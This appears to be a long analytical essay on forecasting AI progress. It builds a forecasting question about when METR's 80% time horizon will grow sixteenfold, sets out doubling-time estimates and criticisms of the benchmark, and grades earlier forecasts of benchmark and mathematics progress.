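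One option is to cancel the question if the measurements stop. But if they stop because models have become too good to measure, canceling excludes the futures with the fastest progress and distorts the forecast. Another option is to treat the event as not having happened, which keeps every future but counts some fast ones as slow. A third is to name a substitute test in advance, although nobody may know how its scores compare with the old ones. Whichever option the writer chooses, the forecaster has to estimate the probability that the measurements will stop.

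A question about the ratio between two models' time horizons is less sensitive to measurement error than one about a fixed number of hours. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human times were systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons themselves could be 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size amounts to 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress if horizons double every four months. It largely cancels out when the question compares two models measured in the same way. It would not cancel out if more skilled people timed the harder tasks, because the doubling time could then be wrong too, and the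 published data cannot rule this out.

### Easy to settle or worth asking

The features that make questions about METR's results easy to settle also make its tasks unlike most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences: the tasks are scored automatically, none involves working with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish a mistake. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of office workers. However, the list doesn't rule out that progress on METR's tasks carries over to office work.

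OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks are closer to what people care about, but outsiders cannot rerun the tasks. Naam also notes that OpenAI changed its method between its September and November reports. Anyone settling a question about those figures would have to trust whatever the company published next.

No single threshold suits every use either. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant if someone checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

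A forecaster can deal with this by first forecasting a question that METR's figures can settle, then estimating how likely the outcome she cares about would be if the answer were yes. If she gives the METR threshold a 60% chance of being reached within two years, and a 50% chance that firms would then let agents do week-long jobs unchecked, the chance of both is 30%. Critics of the benchmark can dispute the 50% estimate while accepting the 60% one.

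### The running question in full

Counting from 1 December 2026, how long will it be until METR publishes an 80% time horizon at least 16 times the highest it has published by that day? The possible answers are:

- within one year, meaning by 1 December 2027;
- after that date, but by 1 December 2028;
- later than that, or never.

The following resolution criteria apply:

1. The starting value is the highest 80% time horizon for any model on METR's website at the end of 1 December 2026. With a starting value of 4 hours, the threshold is 64 hours.
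2. Only METR's own published measurements count. METR decides on the tasks, tools and spending limits.
3. METR's central estimate decides, however wide the interval around it. If METR publishes only a minimum, such as "at least 70 hours", the minimum counts as the estimate.
4. If METR publishes several values for a model and does not say which is its main one, the lowest counts.
5. The date is the day on which METR publishes the value, whenever the model came out.
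6. If METR changes its tasks or methods and re-estimates the model that set the starting value, the threshold becomes 16 times the new estimate. Otherwise it stays the same.
7. If METR corrects or withdraws a qualifying value within 30 days, the correction counts. Later corrections do not.
8. If METR publishes no qualifying value by 1 December 2028, the third answer is correct, whatever the reason.

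Naam read the 4 hours in the first rule from a METR chart, as the value for Claude Mythos Preview. The chart predates the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, so anyone who opens the question should copy the current value from METR's website. If that value were 6 hours, the threshold would be 96 hours, and models would still need four doublings to reach it. The range from 4 to 64 hours is well above the one Fithian found unusually easy for models to cross, so none of the four doublings should be that easy.

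Sixty-four hours is eight working days of eight hours. To measure an 80% horizon of that length, METR needs enough tasks of about that length and longer, with a human completion time for each. A model could therefore be good enough by late 2027 while METR still had no way to show it. The eighth rule could then put that outcome under "later or never". The forecaster's probabilities have to allow for METR's work as well as the models' abilities.

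## Estimating a date from the measured trend

The simplest forecast assumes that time horizons will keep growing as they have so far. To turn that assumption into a date, a forecaster needs the current horizon and the time it takes to double. She also needs reason to believe that a doubling at the top of METR's scale is like the doublings lower down. Whether it is depends on how METR converts passes and failures into a length of time.

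### From test results to a time horizon

METR first times people on its tasks. Typically about four software engineers attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For two people, this is the square root of the product of their times, so one hour and four hours give two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time, for instance because too few people succeeded. Fithian notes that METR used an expert's estimate for these tasks.

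METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results on the same tasks. This is an S-shaped curve that always stays between 0% and 100%. If p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The fraction on the left is the odds of success. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and a 50% chance means even odds. α reflects how capable the model is, and β how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. METR chooses the α and β that best match the model's results, giving less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, which is 2 to the power α/β. The 80% horizon is the length at which the odds are 4 to 1.

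Because the formula uses the logarithm of human time, every doubling of a task's length divides the odds by the same number. Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite. Its odds therefore fell from 4 to 1 to even over 3.4 doublings, which means that each doubling divided them by 1.5:

| Time the task takes a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
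|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 4.0 to 1 | 80% |
| 54 minutes | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 1 hour 48 minutes | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 3 hours 36 minutes | 1.2 to 1 | 54% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 7 hours 12 minutes | 0.8 to 1 | 44% |

Because the curve is this shallow, a modest improvement in success rates lengthens the horizon considerably. A new model with the same slope that succeeded on 60% of the tasks that take nearly five hours (odds of 1.5 to 1) would have twice the horizon. METR's January suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so an improvement of ten percentage points on those is about three tasks.

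METR fits a separate slope β for each model, but it has also tried one slope for all of them. Fithian found that the shared slope better predicted results left out of the fit on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared slope, every model has the same ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons, so both horizons grow at the same rate. Noise in the separate slopes may therefore explain some of the difference in how fast the two horizons grew up to Claude Opus 4.5. That makes it more reasonable to use the trend in 50% horizons, which METR has studied more, for a question about 80% horizons.

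### The trend and the November update

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so steady doubling appears as a straight line, and the models fall roughly along one. METR calculates the horizons without using release dates, so the method doesn't guarantee this pattern.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) gives a reason to expect such a line. Error rates typically fall as a power law in the computing power used for training, so each tenfold increase divides the error rate by about the same factor. Companies have increased computing power exponentially, which would make errors per step fall exponentially over time. The pⁿ formula implies that the length of task a model can finish would then grow exponentially too.

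On this explanation, the trend could end because reducing errors takes disproportionately more computing power. If the error rate were inversely proportional to the square root of computing power, for example, cutting it to a sixteenth would take 256 times as much. Better training methods could provide part of that increase, but the trend would still slow if neither they nor spending kept up.

METR's update of 20 November 2026 found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America. Models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. They failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer quickly, and nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

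The weakness matters to the running question if longer tasks require more judgment. Someone with an hour to fix a program usually knows what a correct result looks like, while someone with eight working days may have to decide which problem to solve first and when to abandon an approach. METR could choose eight-day tasks that avoid most of these decisions, but those tasks would be less typical of eight-day jobs.

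### From a doubling time to a date

If horizons grow by a constant factor, the waiting time follows from one formula:

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current value)

The logarithm counts the doublings that remain. For the running question that is log₂(16), or 4, whatever the starting value.

In January 2026, METR put the doubling time at 89 days for models released since 2024, 131 days for those since 2023, and 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The midpoint of the first two figures is 110 days, or about 3.6 months, which would mean roughly tenfold growth in a year. METR's first estimate, in 2025, was seven months. Counting from 1 December 2026, these rates give the following dates:

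| Basis of the estimate | Doubling time | Four doublings | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models since 2024 | 2.9 months | 12 months | late November 2027 |
| Midpoint of the two recent trends | 3.6 months | 14 months | mid-February 2028 |
| Models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 17 months | early May 2028 |
| Models since 2019 | 6.4 months | 26 months | late January 2029 |
| METR's first estimate | 7 months | 28 months | April 2029 |

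The first row falls just inside the first of the question's three answers, "within one year". The next two rows fall in the second year, and the last two in "later or never".

The formula also assumes that the starting value and the value that settles the question are equally out of date. If METR publishes every result two months after a model's release, both values are two months late and the delays cancel out. But if the record on 1 December belongs to a model released six months earlier, and METR takes two months to measure the model that beats the threshold, the wait is four months shorter than the table shows.

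In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates the horizons of newer models from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A rise of about five points on that index has corresponded to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. His comparisons imply 80% horizons of about 9 hours for OpenAI's models and 6 hours for Google's. If METR's published record were still Claude Mythos Preview's 4 hours, OpenAI's models would already have completed about one of the four doublings.

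Starting from the record can also make a forecast too early, because the model that holds it may have been lucky in the tests. If the record is one doubling above the trend line, the line needs five more doublings to reach the threshold. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 18 months, compared with 14.4 months when counting from the record. A later model could also be lucky and cross the threshold before the trend line does, so a forecaster should add only part of the extra 3.6 months.

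### Which models to include

Measurement noise affects the estimate less than the choice of models does. Suppose horizons appeared to double eight times in two years, but METR had overestimated the last model's horizon by a full doubling. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 allows an error of about that size. The true pace would then be seven doublings in two years, and the answer to the running question would rise from 12 months to just under 14. This example uses a line through only the first and last models, and an error in one model would matter less if the line were fitted to many.

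Other changes to the analysis have similarly small effects. ErnestScribbler found variations of less than 10% in the doubling time, which would change a 17-month answer by less than two months. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but an increase that applies to every model does not change the doubling time. METR's correction of March 2026 lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, or a third of a doubling. Over a two-year trend with eight doublings, that lengthens the doubling time by about 4%. By contrast, using the models since 2019 instead of those since 2024 moves the answer by 14 months.

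One reason to use the shorter period is that developers changed how they train models. Reasoning models arrived in 2024, and a trend that includes GPT-2 mostly describes an earlier method. But some of the recent speed may be temporary, which favors the longer period. Spending on reinforcement learning could grow very quickly while it was a small part of the total, but once it is a large part, it can't keep growing much faster than the whole budget.

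The shorter trend also rests on fewer models, because METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 for its January suite. It left out some that were no longer available and others that had been far from the best when they came out. Several of the newest results are among the least certain. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated 50% horizon was twice that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little evidence of where its abilities ended. The apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact. METR staff warned against relying too heavily on the latest results, which David Rein described as very noisy.

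For the running question, a doubling time of 3.6 months is a reasonable working figure. It gives most weight to the period since reasoning models appeared without relying entirely on the fastest trend. The forecaster's median is then about 14 months, or mid-February 2028, before she allows for the chance that METR will stop publishing or be unable to measure such long horizons. If she trusted older data more, her median would move to 17 or 28 months.

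### Whether every doubling is equally hard

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for models by the same amount. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve shared by all the models, which is how they found the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

They tested the new curve by dividing METR's 79 task families into five groups, fitting the curve to four groups and predicting the results on the fifth. On average, it predicted better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement came from models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

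Fithian and Nguyen do not dispute the exponential growth. They estimated each model's general ability on the tasks without converting it into human time, and their estimates, once stretched to METR's scale, matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart can therefore be a good record of growing ability even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

The objection is stronger when applied to future results. METR's January suite contained tasks of up to about 30 hours, but the running question's threshold is 64 hours if the starting value is 4. Fithian and Nguyen point out that new, longer tasks need not get harder at the same rate as the old ones. Models could make the last two doublings in a few months if difficulty barely rises between 16 and 64 hours, or take years if it rises steeply. Past results can't show which is more likely, because they were collected before anyone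 had tested the models on tasks of that length.

The suite also has few long tasks with measured human times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 96 tasks with measured times in the January suite, leaving out the 66 software actions that take a person less than a minute. Only about 24 of the 96 take longer than 1.3 hours. Running a model more often on the same tasks helps only a little, since it tends to get the same result each time. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

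Timing people on long tasks also takes a lot of work. METR notes in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that measuring a horizon takes many tasks of about that length. If four people each spent 64 hours on each of only 20 tasks, the total would be 5,120 hours, or more than two and a half years of full-time work for one person. METR's November update added much longer tasks, which partly answers this objection for today's models, but measuring the horizons in the running question will require even longer ones.

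### Shorter horizons on real research work

Naam argues that METR's trend misleads people about AI's current level and its growth. At an 80% success rate, the horizons he estimates from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's own research work and 41 times as long as those in Google's.

Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR knew that a specialist could often finish a task faster than its testers, perhaps ten times faster. If a job takes a METR tester ten hours and a specialist one hour, a model that completes it gets a horizon ten times as long on METR's scale as it would on the specialist's. Even after dividing by ten, OpenAI's figure leaves a more than threefold gap. Real requests are also messier than test instructions.

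A constant gap would delay progress on real work without slowing it. For a factor of 33, the delay would be about five doublings, or 18 months at 3.6 months each. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend.

OpenAI's success rates for tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours allow a rough check. Treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and put a curve like METR's through each month's pair of results:

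| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew at close to the pace of METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents became much better at long tasks, but the curve implies little improvement on short ones, because the chance of success fell more gradually with task length in October than in March. If the same pattern held on METR's tasks, the 80% horizon would take more than six years to double four times.

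That conclusion is weakly supported, because it depends on extending the curve from tasks of several hours down to a quarter of an hour. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of 24 minutes and a doubling time of less than eight months. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would keep success rates down.

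Naam makes a strong case that METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of task that companies can safely hand to AI today. His evidence that reliability at work is growing more slowly is suggestive but much weaker. Because the running question resolves on METR's own measurements, his figures are only a modest reason to move a median forecast later. They are a much stronger reason to doubt that a yes resolution would mean companies could leave eight-day projects to AI.

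### S-shaped curves for a single benchmark

A benchmark score can't rise above 100%, so extending a straight line or an exponential through past scores eventually gives impossible values. Forecasters can use an S-shaped curve instead. The usual version assumes that the odds of a correct answer, rather than the score itself, grow by a constant factor in each period.

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 20% to 50% in six months. The odds of a correct answer have risen from 1:4 to 1:1, a fourfold increase. If the odds keep quadrupling every six months, the score reaches 80% after another six months and 94% six months after that. The six-month gain shrinks from 30 points to 14, although the models improve at a constant rate when measured by odds.

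This method needs an assumption about the highest possible score. If a fifth of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong, a perfect model might score only 80%. A curve with that ceiling, drawn through the same two scores, reaches 71% after six more months and 78% after a year. Early scores are weak evidence of which ceiling is right, so a forecaster should look for estimates of the benchmark's error rate.

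S-shaped scores and exponentially growing horizons can describe the same progress. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* treats the horizon as a transformation of an error rate, so the horizon can grow without limit as the error rate falls towards zero. With Claude Opus 4.5's slope, every doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success on tasks of any fixed length by 1.5. A sixteenfold increase in the horizon, which is four doublings, multiplies the odds by about five. That would raise a model's chance of completing an eight-hour task from 43% to 79%.

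An S-shaped curve can help estimate when a benchmark will become saturated. The curve alone isn't enough to estimate when models will reason reliably over many steps, because a score near 100% on existing tasks doesn't show how a model would do on longer ones.

### Simulations in which AI speeds up AI research

Extending a trend assumes that the causes of past progress will continue in much the same way. A simulation represents some of those causes separately and lets their strength change. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, has built one called the AI Futures Model. In outline, it works as a loop:

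1. Computing power and human research work produce better AI systems. The model tracks progress as effective compute, which counts a more efficient training method as if it were extra computing power.
2. More effective compute gives AI greater abilities. Time horizons play a large part in estimating how much greater.
3. More capable AI does more of the research, which raises effective compute faster and starts the loop again.

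Progress speeds up if AI's contribution grows quickly enough, but slower growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers counteracts this. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that, if progress continued at the pace the project had measured, AI would go from fully automating coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. When the project used its model to account for slower growth in computing power and human labour, the period became mid-2028 to mid-2030. The project has since revised its forecasts, most recently in November, according to the blogger thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

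Feedback could change the answer to the running question. If the doubling time starts at 3.6 months and stays constant, four doublings take 14.4 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 12.4 months. If each takes 25% less, they take just under 10 months, and the answer changes to "within one year". If each takes 10% longer because spending slows, they take 16.7 months. The differences grow quickly with more doublings. Ten would take 36 months at a constant rate, 23 months if each took 10% less time than the one before, and 57 months if each took 10% more.

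A simulation can represent a change that no past trend contains, but someone has to choose its parameters. The AI Futures Project says that most of its uncertainty is about how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power. For example, one central path in its figures at the speed of *AI 2027* has 80% horizons of about three working weeks at the end of 2026, while a path at the same speed in its newer model has horizons of about a year. The model also leaves out AI's contribution to designing better hardware, which would speed up progress once AI took over more of the research.

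Evidence on the strength of the feedback is hard for outsiders to examine. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over only four doublings, moderate feedback changes the estimated date less than the choice between METR's recent and older trends does. A forecaster can therefore keep the 14-month median and account for feedback by giving more probability to dates well before it.

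## How earlier forecasts of language-model reasoning turned out

The 14-month median for the running question assumes that the recent trend will continue. People have made similar forecasts since at least 2021, and enough deadlines have passed to compare many of them with the results. This record can help a forecaster decide how far to trust a trend, and whether she is more likely to underestimate or overestimate the pace of progress.

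### Competition mathematics, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, launched a contest to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks. His research group had helped to create two of them, the MATH competition problems and the MMLU exams. Contestants entered their forecasts on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. They predicted the best score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, and the first deadline gave these results:

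| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to postgraduate level | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat above forecast |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising pictures that someone has altered to fool the model | 70.4% | Somewhat below forecast |

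The MATH and MMLU results were both far into the upper tails of the forecasters' ranges. Hypermind limited how wide a range people could enter, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU but can't explain the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong track record, to predict the best MATH score in 2026, with no limit on the width of its range. The group saw about a 75% chance that the score would still be below 50.3% by then.

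The size of the miss was partly luck, though, because a forecast for a fixed date can depend heavily on a single release. Google's Minerva model set the 50.3% record on the day of the deadline, and the previous best was about 7%. If Google had published a day later, the contestants' forecast of 12.7% would have been a modest overestimate.

In July 2022, Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023. Both results were well within his range. The MATH score, 69.6%, fell at his 41st percentile, meaning he had given a 41% chance to a lower score, and the MMLU score fell at his 66th percentile. He had listed ways in which models might improve, such as greater size and better methods for getting them to write out their working, and estimated how much each would add. He overlooked that developers would also train the larger models on more data, which was an important source of improvement.

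Users of the forecasting website Metaculus did about as well as Steinhardt. The Hypermind forecasters missed badly on MMLU for a second year. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing methods should already give 74.2%. Two good results don't prove that Steinhardt's method works, but the Hypermind forecasters' mistake was avoidable, because a forecast of next year's best score should rarely be lower than what developers could reach with existing methods.

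### The tournament of 2022

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people forecast threats to humanity and related developments. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, generalists with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of these concerned AI's abilities, and the table gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened.

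| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians. The result surprised superforecasters, but this miss alone doesn't show that they were badly calibrated. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but weaker than four unrelated surprises would be, because general improvements in language models raised all four results.

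Some superforecasters seem to have started from old information. In the tournament's first round, superforecasters as a group gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. Minerva reached 50.3% around the time they made those forecasts, and they raised their estimates considerably in the later round.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, so the superforecasters' weakness was specific to AI. Both groups were too optimistic about clean energy, so they did not simply underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

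Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a formula that extended the existing trend, or one that assumed no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The comparison supports using a trend as a starting point, but it doesn't show that a formula would have predicted the Olympiad result.

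### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Around the end of 2024, the organisation AI Digest began asking people to forecast AI progress to the end of 2025. It received 421 responses, most of them from people it had reached through its newsletter and its posts on X. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so this was an unusually bullish crowd. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, helped to analyse the results:

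| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

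On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a strong human solution. The starting scores for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include results from o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. Some people answered before the announcement, when the best FrontierMath score was 2%.

These forecasts were much better than those of 2021. However, the near-perfect median on FrontierMath combined two groups whose errors offset each other. The median before o3's announcement was about 30% too low, and the median afterwards was about 10% too high. The later forecasters had seen a score jump from 2% to 24% and expected more such jumps than occurred.

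The forecast errors on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified look different when measured by the odds of a correct answer, which grow by a constant factor when a model improves steadily. Respondents expected the odds to roughly triple on both benchmarks, but they rose by a factor of 8.5 on Cybench and 1.7 on SWE-bench Verified. On OSWorld, the odds rose by a factor of 8, while respondents had expected less than 5, so that forecast was further off than the 12.6-point difference suggests.

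Some respondents underestimated Cybench scores because they thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test. Others did not extrapolate from past scores and said only that the tasks looked hard. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents reasoned that companies were working hard to raise their scores and that scores usually rise quickly at that stage. Epoch AI was puzzled that the result was not closer to 90% and doubted that faulty problems explained the gap.

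OpenAI later audited the benchmark and found that about 82 of its 500 problems had tests that rejected correct solutions, which makes that explanation more likely. A model that failed all 82 and solved the rest would score about 84%, though a model could score higher by passing some of the faulty tests. Some of the forecasters' apparent optimism about AI may have been misplaced trust in the benchmark.

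Respondents did worse on questions about the wider world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting value of $4.7 billion. Many assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold, but even tripling a better starting value of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Respondents overestimated public concern about technology, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

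People who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well on the one-year benchmark questions as those who expected them later. Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, which did reasonably well on the benchmarks, where between 70% and 87% contained the result, but only 58% did on revenue.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a detailed forecast in which AI begins to automate its own development. In early 2026 its publisher, the AI Futures Project, compared the predictions for 2025 with what had happened and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

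The project got that number by averaging across categories such as revenue and computing power. A simple average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power. The project preferred the category average, which is lower and less flattering than either.

*AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by the middle of 2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. It put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $18 billion, slightly below the actual figure of about $20 billion. Some of its descriptions were cautious and held up well. It predicted that the AI agents of 2025 would be impressive in selected examples but unreliable in practice, and that agents for everyday personal tasks would struggle to attract users.

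The AI Futures Project mistakenly drew a curve of 80% time horizons that rose faster than its own model implied. METR's 80% horizon advanced at 0.66 times the pace predicted by that curve and 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central path from the model. The project disclosed the mistake and reported both numbers. The second is a better test of the model, but the first is the fair way to judge the forecast that readers saw.

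Another grade may already need revising. The scenario had predicted that AI would speed up software research by a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026, and the project judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than predicted. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi puts this several months ahead of the scenario and adds that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

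The two measures differ because METR looked at how quickly the models improved, while the scenario described how much AI helps with research. METR's range also includes results well behind the scenario. Still, the prediction seemed too fast at the start of the year and about right by the end.

Three AI Futures Project staff also took part in the AI Digest survey. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that one did worst on SWE-bench Verified and the other two on RE-Bench, and that all three had expected faster progress than occurred. People who believe in rapid progress can overestimate it, even in a period when most forecasters predict too little.

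### Forecasts of METR's 80% horizon

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to forecast the longest 80% time horizon an AI model would achieve by the end of the year. The longest when the survey began was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

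On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a value of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This doubled the record in a day, with more than seven months of the year left. Naam later read a METR chart as putting the same model at about 4 hours, which is above all three medians.

The experts' forecast amounts to one doubling every seven months, which was METR's original estimate of the trend. METR had since replaced it with estimates of much faster growth. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to about 7.5 hours by the end of the year. It may not get that far, but the experts' median proved too low within weeks or months.

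Their longer-term forecast implied even slower growth. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Superforecasters chose 2028, and the public chose 2037. For the experts, growth from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours at the start of 2030 would mean one doubling every 29 months. These two figures are median answers to separate questions, so perhaps no individual expert believed both.

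This is the closest precedent for the running question, because both concern the same quantity and use measurements from the same source. Someone reasoning like LEAP's median expert would expect four doublings to take at least 28 months, instead of 14.

### Comparing groups, and the surprise in mathematics

Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared forecasts from several groups with progress over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, but reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well.

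Benjamin Todd is not a neutral judge, because he argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he also graded his own forecasts and found that he had underestimated the pace of progress. As a LEAP panellist, he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026, but it reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he predicted 23% for the end of 2026, but models reached 53% a year earlier. He did better on METR's 80% horizon, with a forecast of six hours for the end of 2026 and a range of roughly five to nine.

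Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Early in 2025, he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also thought in percentage points, which made a rise from 2% to 4% look tiny. He came to see it as comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised almost everyone. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem, such as one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. LEAP's experts expected much faster progress. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Todd gave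 a 7% chance that AI would do so by December 2027.

OpenAI claimed in September 2026 to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. Mathematicians have yet to validate the proof formally, and Todd notes that this could take several years. If the proof fails, the forecasts about the Millennium Prize may still turn out to be accurate. That would not make the forecasters right about mathematics in general, because the FrontierMath scores do not depend on the proof.

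Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Models can far exceed expectations on hard problems, as they did in mathematics, while most workplaces change little.

### Bets and claims about what models cannot do

Other people made bets or flat statements rather than answering surveys. In early 2022, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who disagreed about how suddenly AI would advance, recorded how likely they thought an AI was to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest. Christiano gave it 8%, and Yudkowsky at least 16%.

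Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42 in July 2025, enough for gold. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records this as a hit for Yudkowsky, which is generous because he may have given the event only a 16% chance. He does deserve credit for giving it twice the probability that Christiano did. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have come out ahead by a much smaller ratio, having given that outcome 92% to Yudkowsky's 84%.

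The economist Bryan Caplan, known for a long winning streak in public bets, was more confident. In January 2023, after ChatGPT earned a D on one of his midterms, he bet Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, that no AI would be able to get As on five of six of his midterms by January 2029. He had judged the technology by a version that its developers were about to replace, and GPT-4 got an A in March 2023. One A was not enough to settle the bet, but it surprised Caplan about two months into the six years he had allowed for progress.

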